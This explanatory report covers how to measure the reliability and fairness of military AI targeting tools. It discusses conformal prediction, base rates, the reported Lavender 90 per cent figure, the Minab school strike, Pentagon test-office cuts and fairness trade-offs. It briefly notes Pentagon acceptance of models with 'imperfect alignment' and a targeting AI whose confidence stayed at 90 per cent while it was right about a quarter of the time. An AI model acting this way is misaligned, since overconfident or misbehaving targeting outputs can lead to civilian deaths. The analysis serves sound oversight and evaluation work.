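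### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes the classifier as a whole, but an analyst looking at one truck would also like to know whether the classifier is unsure about it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single label with a list of labels and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told an Army workshop in 2022 that the method is an add-on that works with any black-box model.

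Suppose the classifier now gives each vehicle a score for each of four labels, and the scores add up to 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Testers set aside n labelled images that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each image they calculate a misfit, which is large when the true label differs from what the model predicted. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for the true label.
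3. They sort the n misfits from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will tolerate. This value is the threshold.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

With 99 images and an α of 0.1, the testers take the 90th misfit. If that misfit is 0.7, the software lists every label with a score of at least 0.3. Suppose the truck at the edge of the village scores 0.48 for "military truck", 0.37 for "civilian lorry", 0.09 for "ambulance" and 0.06 for "bus". The list is then "military truck or civilian lorry", so the analyst knows that the image alone does not settle which it is.

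The guarantee, usually called coverage, is

1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two misfits are equal. The argument for the lower limit is short. Add the new image's misfit (for its true label, which nobody knows yet) to the 99 old ones. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is within the threshold when it takes one of the first 90 places, which happens with probability 90/100. The quality of the model plays no part in this. A poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but its lists are longer and less useful.

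The ranking depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails when the calibration images are from summer and the new image is from winter, because the new image is then more likely to have an unusual misfit.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

Coverage of 90 per cent is an average across all vehicles, so it can be much lower for one type. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, and the list contains the right label for 880 of the other 900 vehicles (97.8 per cent) but for only 20 of the ambulances. The total is 900 out of 1,000, so the guarantee holds, even though the list omits "ambulance" for 80 of the 100 ambulances. In Roth's extreme case, a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of the population has no coverage at all under a 95 per cent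 guarantee.

He suggested calibrating separately for each group, so that ambulances get their own threshold, based only on images of ambulances. This requires more data, since a 99 per cent guarantee for ambulances needs at least 99 labelled images of them, and it usually makes the lists of possible labels longer. Groups also overlap, because an ambulance may be military or civilian and may appear by day or at night. Roth presented an algorithm that keeps coverage close to its target in many overlapping groups at once, even when conditions change unexpectedly. However, it achieves this over a long run of predictions by correcting itself as the true labels come in, and in war those labels may arrive late or never. Somebody must also choose the groups beforehand, and may not think to include ambulances.

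Selection causes a similar problem. If analysts act only when "military truck" is the sole entry on the list, they need to know how often that list is right. The 90 per cent figure does not measure this, because it averages over all lists.

### What breaks the bounds in war

Both the rule of three and conformal prediction assume that future cases resemble the sample. War undermines that assumption in several ways, and testers have a partial remedy for each.

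The most important cases may be so rare that a random sample contains too few of them. If one image in 1,000 shows an ambulance beside a rocket launcher, 30,000 random images contain about 30 such scenes. If the system makes no errors on the whole sample, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the limit for that scene is about 10 per cent. Testers can look for such scenes on purpose, and 3,000 without an error would lower that limit to 1 in 1,000. They can also stage or simulate the scenes, but then the limit applies to staged or simulated scenes. Heather Frase, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out at the Army workshop that radar testers can draw on 80 years of gradual changes and past results. AI has little such history, so she proposed that programmes collect and share their test data.

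Distribution shift can undo a bound without anyone noticing. Suppose testing has limited the failure rate to 1 per cent, and 5 per cent of the images in a new theatre are of a sort that the test never included. The classifier could fail on all of those, so the overall limit becomes

0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%.

Military readiness reviews can miss this. Level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale for new technology requires a prototype in an operational environment, but Browne and Bailey (2025) note in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The most direct remedy is to label a few hundred fresh images from the new theatre and calculate a new limit. Software can also raise an alarm when incoming images look unlike the test images, but it will miss a change in the correct label for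 images that look the same, as when the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary civilian lorries.

An enemy who adapts is a harder problem because he does not choose his cases at random. A classifier may be right about 99.9 per cent of images and still miss every vehicle under one pattern of netting. Once the enemy finds that pattern, he will use it everywhere, and the failure rate on his vehicles will approach 100 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why ordinary test plans may not find such weaknesses before the enemy does. Aircraft testers can sample selected speeds and altitudes and estimate the behaviour in between, because they know from physics where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. Machine-learning failures can lie scattered between the tested points,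 and usually no theory predicts where. The guidebook therefore recommends searching for failures deliberately, using each test to choose the next. Such a search is valuable, but if it finds nothing, testers cannot use that result to estimate the failure rate, because they did not pick their cases at random.

A statistical bound, like a proof, applies to only one version of the model, so each update needs new evidence. If a new model arrives every 30 days, claiming fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 requires 1,000 scored cases a day with no failures, while claiming fewer than 1 in 100 requires only ten a day, which a small team could manage. Testers can save work by running the old and new classifiers on the same images and examining only those where the labels differ, because the old scores still apply to the rest. But if developers tune each new version until it passes the same test, the score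 is no longer evidence about new cases, so testers must keep adding images that the developers have never seen.

The comparison helps less with the language-model assistant, because two versions will seldom word a summary identically. Its prompts also almost never repeat, since each contains a new set of reports. Testers can instead define a population, such as every summary request from one intelligence office in one month, draw 300 requests at random and check each summary against its reports. If all 300 pass, the failure rate for that month's requests is below about 1 per cent. Running each prompt ten times is worthwhile, because the software picks its words partly at random, but the 3,000 resulting summaries are not equivalent to a sample of 3,000 separate requests. The result also gives little indication of how the assistant will perform in the first week of a war, when analysts ask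 about places and units that nobody mentioned the month before.

### Pentagon guidance and the cuts to its test office

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It acknowledges many of these limits, chiefly that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Errors in machine-learning systems often follow no predictable statistical distribution, so the guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. It also recommends that they join a project early, check that its requirements are testable, and keep the full history of the system's reliability. It leaves most guidance on generative AI for later editions.

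Operational testing comes later and puts a system in the hands of troops under realistic conditions. It is the stage most likely to reveal a distribution shift before the system is used in war. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee such tests independently. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions which slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

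Sources differ on the office's earlier size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a table in which the posts for May 2025 add up to 89. Both sources give 30 posts after the order, and GAO's table shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly because some were cancelled or merged.

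GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track route for new systems to avoid some operational tests. These findings concern weapons programmes in general and do not show that any particular AI tool went untested.

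Members of the two congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth on 12 August 2026 to reverse the cuts. In their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2026) released, they also objected that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports let people outside the department learn how well major weapons performed in tests.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

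The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January favours speed even more. It introduced the 30-day rule, and Hegseth made a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying models. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

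The department argues that military AI is a race and that delay carries its own risks, because commercial models improve so fast that a careful two-year test would leave troops with an obsolete one. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that the department should accept models that don't always behave as intended. He wants small teams to give operators AI, gather feedback within days and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling barriers to testing and data sharing operational risks, "not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

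Part of this argument is statistically sound. A new model may well make fewer mistakes than the tested one it replaces, and real use supplies the cases that a test range lacks. But field use yields a failure rate only if somebody checks the outputs and records the mistakes. The strategy's measures of success are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. They don't include an error rate, so usage can rise while a tool's mistakes go unnoticed.

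Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But they point out that in May 2026 the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or infrastructure for evaluation. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not assign an office or any money to the task. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste may defeat its own purpose, since operators who discover a model's failures for themselves may stop using it.

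Since August the department has started some work on testing. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a programme that promises young companies faster testing within a year, according to MeriTalk's *DIU Launches Bridge Program to Speed Commercial Tech Adoption*. On 27 October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, ordered a study of how commercial AI gets onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will cover security approvals that several parts of the department could share and ways to manage AI models.

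Without monitoring after deployment, nobody would know when a failure rate measured beforehand was no longer accurate. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*,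 recommended that the department address the shortage.

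## Accuracy when the true answer is uncertain

To calculate a failure rate, a tester has to count mistakes, and she can do that only if she knows the right answers. To check a wartime target list, she may have to rely on the same intelligence that was used to produce it. The measured accuracy also depends on which cases she includes, how common real targets are among them, and who decided which answers were correct.

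### Four ways to count

Suppose a system flags people or objects as military. Every case then falls into one of four groups.

| | Really military | Not military |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right: (TP + TN) / all cases.
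- Sensitivity is the share of military cases that it flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of non-military cases that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).

A commander deciding whether to approve a strike on a truck that software has flagged needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the flag is correct. Sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough to calculate it.

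### The base rate

The missing number is the base rate, the share of cases examined that belong to the class sought. Suppose a system with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity screens 100,000 people for members of an armed group. The army uses it in one region where 1 per cent of the people are members and in another where 20 per cent are.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
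| Members | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Members flagged | 900 | 18,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 69% |
| Members missed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In the first region, 11 of every 12 people flagged are civilians. In the second, about two thirds of the flags are right. The software is the same in both, and so is its accuracy, but a flag means something very different to the commander. The general formula, with b for the base rate, is

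positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because even a small error rate among many civilians produces more flags than the few members do. The accuracy figure does not reflect this, since a program that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate in the first region, nine points more than the real system.

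A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose another source, also with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, tests everyone flagged in the first region. It flags 810 of the 900 members and 990 of the 9,900 civilians, so 45 per cent of the people flagged twice are members. A second source that uses the same phone records adds little, as does a second classifier trained on the same images.

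In practice the commander has to estimate the base rate, because an army that knew exactly how many members lived in a region would have less need for the software. The rate also changes during a war as fighters move or civilians flee.

### What a confidence score is worth

Many systems give a score along with the flag. A system is calibrated if its scores match the frequencies: of all the images that score 0.8, 80 per cent really show a military vehicle. As a formula,

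P(military | score = s) = s, for every score s.

Calibration helps an analyst judge how much to trust each output, but it isn't enough by itself. A program that scored every image at the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet its scores wouldn't distinguish a tank from a bus.

A learned system can be badly calibrated in the conditions where it performs worst. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave an example in 2021, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program was right about 25 per cent of the time when testers gave it data from an unfamiliar viewing angle. According to Simpson, its confidence stayed at 90 per cent. An analyst could not have detected the low accuracy from the confidence scores alone.

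A change of base rate can ruin calibration even if the images look the same. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on a collection in which half the pictures showed military vehicles. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Since the odds started out even, the image has multiplied them by 4. Over a province where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the same image raises them to 4 to 99. The analyst still sees a score of 0.8, but the probability that the vehicle is military is about 4 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate.

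### Who decides what was correct

All these measures compare the system's output with ground truth, the answer that testers treat as correct. Testers know this answer for the simulated aircraft in a collision-avoidance test, but in intelligence work it is usually somebody's judgement.

Errors in the labels distort the score. Suppose analysts label pictures of 1,000 trucks and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect classifier would score only 90 per cent, because its answers would differ from the labels on those 100 trucks, while a classifier that reproduced the analysts' mistakes would score 100 per cent despite being right about only 900 trucks. Having a second analyst label the same pictures shows how consistent the labels are, but two people looking at a blurred image can agree and both be wrong. Sensor coverage also affects which cases get labelled. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*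 lists sensor availability and deception among the sources of bias in military data. If drones film roads often but orchards rarely, the test data will contain few vehicles hidden among trees.

People can disagree about a label even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 60 fight for an organisation's armed wing, 30 work for its police or civil defence, and 10 have no connection to it. The positive predictive value is 90 per cent if "correct" means "affiliated with the organisation" and 60 per cent if it means "fighter". Choosing between those definitions is a legal and moral decision, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which one the tester chose.

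After a strike, analysts often cannot establish whether the system labelled the target correctly. A damage assessment can confirm that a building collapsed without showing who was inside or what they did. Analysts also have little reason to investigate the people and buildings that the system never flagged, so nobody learns how many real targets it missed. These errors can feed back into the data. If an army records everyone killed in its strikes as a fighter, the civilians among them become examples of fighters. A model trained on those records will flag more people like them, and a test based on the same records will count those flags as correct.

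### The 90 per cent figure for Lavender

Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, based his account on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. They also said that officers knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

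The officers said the figure came from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The staff found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its wide use. The figure is therefore a positive predictive value, although the officers called it accuracy. The check was well designed in that it sampled randomly from real use and addressed the question a commander would ask about a flagged person. If the checkers' answers were right, the sample was also large enough to rule out an error rate far above 10 per cent.

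It is harder to say whether they were right, because the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. Elsewhere in the article, Abraham describes the same 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, which implies a stricter test. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians, because it learned from people with civilian patterns of communication. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted many of those civilians as correct selections.

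It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. A senior officer, B., said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who opened the file and found a known militant's phone number would probably have confirmed the match, even if someone else now had the phone.

The threshold also moved. B. told Abraham that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of "operative" brought in police and civil defence staff. An accuracy figure measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one. Suppose 90 per cent of the first 20,000 people flagged are militants, and lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, 60 per cent of whom are militants. The proportion of militants among all 37,000 is then 76 per cent.

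The original claim is demanding because the base rate is low. +972 Magazine, which published Abraham's investigation, later reported on an Israeli military intelligence list of 47,653 people considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, about 2 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. This base rate is rough, because the magazine could not verify the captured documents behind the list and the list is later than Lavender's 37,000. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were on the list, Lavender would have found 33,300 militants, a sensitivity of about 70 per cent, and wrongly flagged 3,700 of some 2.25 million other people, a specificity of 99.8 per cent. With a specificity of 90 per cent, it would have flagged more than 200,000 civilians.

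Testers would need reliable information about many ordinary civilians to confirm a specificity that high, and the training method does not supply it. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer about a tool it believes to be Lavender or a close relative. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which the data contain some people the army already suspects and a large population nobody has classified. The data include no confirmed civilians, so engineers cannot calculate a specificity from them without assuming a base rate. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war require attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and that such scores reverse this presumption.

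The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, which covers members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Abraham's sources, however, said that checks on junior targets took about 20 seconds, just long enough to establish that the person was a man. They also said that after strikes on junior targets, the army skipped its usual check on who had died.

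The IDF's reply gives no error rate of its own. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a second-hand report of an internal check, and the military disputes that the software did the job the check supposedly measured.

### The school in Minab

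On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the Pentagon's investigation is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings and says it is still investigating.

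The evidence that the data was outdated is strong. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound in Iran. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. The New York Times (2026) had reported the same basic cause in March: officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

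No public finding shows that AI misidentified the school. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials Bloomberg cited did not explain how much of that recommendation was the software's work. They criticized some Central Command staff for relying too much on Maven's AI and expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not say why the staff did so. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

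The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a July CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if the alerts belonged to a different part of the system from the AI functions that staff were relying on. If the CNN account is right, better software might not have prevented the strike.

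Other safeguards were weak. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Staff had to finish target lists quickly, and with Maven they did work in minutes that used to take hours. In mid-September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

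The old classification would have made an accuracy test misleading. If testers had scored a targeting tool against the main intelligence database the day before the strike, they would have marked it correct for recommending the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and wrong for rejecting it. They could have found the mistake only by checking the database against another source, such as recent images or the 2019 analyst's notes.

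### Comparing software with people

Defenders of these tools reply that people face the same uncertainty. People misidentified the target of the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, and left the Minab record uncorrected for years. One of the officers Abraham quotes said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Ben Van Roo, who has a business interest in defence AI, asks in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* whether AI might prevent the next Minab. If analysts make more mistakes than the software on the same cases, refusing to use the software because it is imperfect would lead to more deaths.

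The argument is sound but limited, and few published figures can test it. The best-known comparison comes from *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), in which Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Engineers have had more than two years to improve the models since then, so the figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy today. They were also hard to interpret at the time, because "correctly identified a tank" could mean the share of tanks found or the share of "tank" labels that were right, and there was no matching human figure for snow.

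Speed is easier to compare than accuracy. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. To judge whose plans were better, someone would have to score both sets by the same standard, preferably without knowing who wrote which.

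A fair comparison of accuracy would require several things:

- The people and the software work on the same cases, in the proportions that occur in the field, so that the base rate is realistic.
- They have the information and the time that they would have in use. An analyst with a day and three other sources is doing a different job from one with 20 seconds.
- The correct answers come from a better source than either side had, such as an exercise in which the testers parked the vehicles themselves, or a later inspection on the ground.
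- The testers report missed targets and false flags separately, since one side may make fewer mistakes overall but hit more civilians.
- They also test analysts who use the software, because that is how armed forces say they use it.

The last of these can change the conclusion. Suppose that on 1,000 images, the analysts and the software are both right about 800, only the analysts are right about 90, only the software is right about 60, and both are wrong about 50. The analysts are then right about 890 images and the software about 860. A team that always knew which answer to believe would get 950 right, but a team that always deferred to the software would get 860, fewer than the analysts alone.

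For legal categories, the third requirement may be impossible to meet fully. Testers can ask two panels of military lawyers to read the same files and see how often they agree. If the panels disagree about 15 files in 100, a three-point gap in accuracy between software and analysts could easily come from the choice of panel.

Even if the software matched human accuracy, an army might use it to attack far more targets. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars Israel's list of people to kill in their homes contained a few dozen senior commanders. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 40 people would include four mistakes and a list of 37,000 would include 3,700.

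The harm from a false flag also depends on what people do with it. Suppose software searches a target list for sites that have become civilian, as an up-to-date check might have done at Minab. If 1 per cent of 13,000 targets have changed, a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity flags 117 of the 130 changed sites and 1,287 unchanged ones. Only 8 per cent of its flags are correct, the same share as in the region with few members of the armed group. Acting on a false flag in that region could kill a civilian, while checking one on the target list takes an analyst the time to look at a recent photograph. She has about 1,400 sites to check instead of 13,000.

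## Defining and measuring bias and fairness in military use

The commander who has to approve the strike also wants to know whether the software makes more mistakes with one group's vehicles than with another's. An overall error rate can hide this difference because it is an average. If two communities own equal numbers of civilian vehicles, a classifier that wrongly flags 10 per cent of all the vehicles could wrongly flag 2 per cent of one community's and 18 per cent of the other's. Testers who know who owns each vehicle can easily calculate separate figures, but it is harder to decide which figures ought to be equal, and more testing does not settle that.

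### Four meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least four things, and each needs a different test:

- A systematic error in one direction. Software that estimates how many civilians are inside a building has this bias if its estimates are too low on average.
- Unequal error between groups, as with the two communities' vehicles.
- Skewed data, in which some people, places or situations appear more or less often than they do in the area of use.
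- A leaning towards certain policies, such as a language model's tendency to recommend force.

One kind of bias can occur without another. If the software's estimates are five people too high in northern towns and five too low in southern ones, the average error may be zero, but civilians in the south are at greater risk. Skewed data often cause unequal errors, but these can also occur with balanced data, for example if one community's farm lorries look more like army trucks.

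*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that experts disagree on whether bias is always bad. Some use the word neutrally and would say that a weapon programmed to seek one type of enemy tank has a useful bias towards that tank. SIPRI defines bias more narrowly, as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". A tester can measure an inclination but needs a standard of fairness to call it a bias in SIPRI's sense.

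### What fairness can mean in war

The law of war requires armed forces to treat combatants and civilians differently, so a measure of fairness has to compare people in the same legal position, such as two civilians from different communities.

The prohibition of adverse distinction is the rule closest to a ban on bias. It forbids parties to a conflict from treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion, birth or any similar status. According to SIPRI, a camp that withholds food from some prisoners because of their sexual orientation discriminates directly, while a camp that serves every prisoner the same meal, whatever their religion allows them to eat, may discriminate indirectly.

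SIPRI takes its test for an unlawful distinction from human rights law. The distinction must leave people worse off than others in a relevantly similar situation, because of an identifiable characteristic such as sex or age, and without an objective and reasonable justification. Lawyers agree that the rule against such distinctions protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners, but disagree on whether it also covers the choice of targets. Some states and legal experts have said it does, though most states have not addressed the question.

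Even if the rule does not cover targeting, an army can break other rules by using a biased tool. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must take constant care to spare civilians. According to SIPRI, negligently failing to take these precautions can be unlawful even without intent to harm. Much depends on whether the bias was reasonably foreseeable. An army that has measured a large disparity could hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable, and an army that never tested for disparities might have to explain why.

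### Three measures of equal treatment

Consider again a system that flags people as members of an armed group. An army uses it in two districts, A and B, each home mostly to a different community. Three common measures of fairness compare the districts in different ways:

- Equal flag rates: the system flags the same share of people in both districts, so P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
- Equal error rates: it flags the same share of civilians in both (the false-flag rate) and overlooks the same share of members in both (the miss rate).
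- Equal predictive value: its flags are right equally often, so P(member | flagged, A) = P(member | flagged, B).

A civilian has most reason to care about the false-flag rate, which is her chance of being wrongly flagged, while the commander has most reason to care about predictive value, because she wants flags to be equally reliable wherever they come from.

Equal flag rates are the least convincing of these measures in war. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers them well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal flag rates would require a targeting system to flag as many people in a peaceful district as in an equally large one full of fighters.

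### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. The proof needs only a little algebra. Let b be the base rate, v the predictive value and m the miss rate in a district of N people. The district has bN members, and the system flags (1 − m)bN of them. Since a share v of all flags is correct, each correct flag comes with (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of civilians flagged, and dividing by the (1 − b)N civilians in the district gives

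false-flag rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same in both districts but b differs, the false-flag rates must differ too. The table shows this for base rates of 20 and 5 per cent.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Members (base rate) | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Members flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Civilians flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
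| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | about 1% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but a civilian in A is nearly five times as likely to receive one.

Changing the system to equalise the false-flag rates makes something else unequal. If it flags 5 per cent of civilians in both districts and its miss rate stays the same, it flags 475 civilians and 400 members in B, and predictive value there falls to 46 per cent. If engineers instead lower A's false-flag rate to B's level and keep predictive value at 80 per cent, the system can flag only 84 civilians and 337 members in A, and it misses 83 per cent of the members. Equalising the overall flag rates does no better, because at a rate of 20 per cent the system flags 2,000 people in B, of whom at most 500 are members.

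In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, civilians have the same average score in both groups, and members have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why these clash. If the scores are calibrated, 100 people with a score of 0.3 include 30 members, and their scores also add up to 30. The scores in a whole district therefore add up to its number of members. With x as the average score of civilians and y as that of members, this means

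(1 − b)x + by = b, or x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y).

In district A, x must equal 0.25 × (1 − y), and in district B it must equal about 0.053 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every member scores 1 and every civilian scores 0. All three conditions therefore hold only if the system is never wrong or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof applies to scores from any source, so human analysts face the same conflict.

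### What a proof of fairness leaves open

Engineers can prove that a system has some fairness-related properties. For example, a verifier might show that changing only a person's recorded religion never changes whether the system flags that person. This rules out direct use of religion, but the system can still respond to dialect, neighbourhood or type of phone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, fairness measures conflict even though the scoring rule does not use group membership as an input.

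Equal error rates are harder to prove because they depend on the population as well as the software. An engineer could verify them for a fixed list of people whose true status is known, but the result might not hold for next month's list.

Proving that a system satisfies one fairness measure also doesn't settle which measure to use. If a vendor proves that its flags have equal predictive value in A and B, a lawyer for A's civilians can reply that her clients are five times as likely as civilians in B to end up on the list. Both are right about the numbers. The vendor's measure matters because, if flags were less reliable in one district, analysts who gave every flag the same weight would put more civilians at risk per strike there. The lawyer can argue that a civilian should not face a greater risk because some of her neighbours are fighters. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend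 one definition over another.

An army may do more good by reducing errors than by distributing them evenly. Suppose it checks everyone flagged in district A against an independent source with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity. The number of civilians flagged falls from 400 to 40, and the number of members from 1,600 to 1,440. The districts' predictive values and miss rates are no longer equal, but 360 fewer civilians are at risk. The army also misses 160 more members, and somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

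### Why armed forces can seldom calculate these measures

To compare error rates by religion or ethnicity, testers need to know the religion or ethnicity of thousands of people. Drone images rarely show either, and an army that has such data or error rates may keep them classified. Experts told SIPRI that collecting data detailed enough to represent a local population may require more surveillance of that population.

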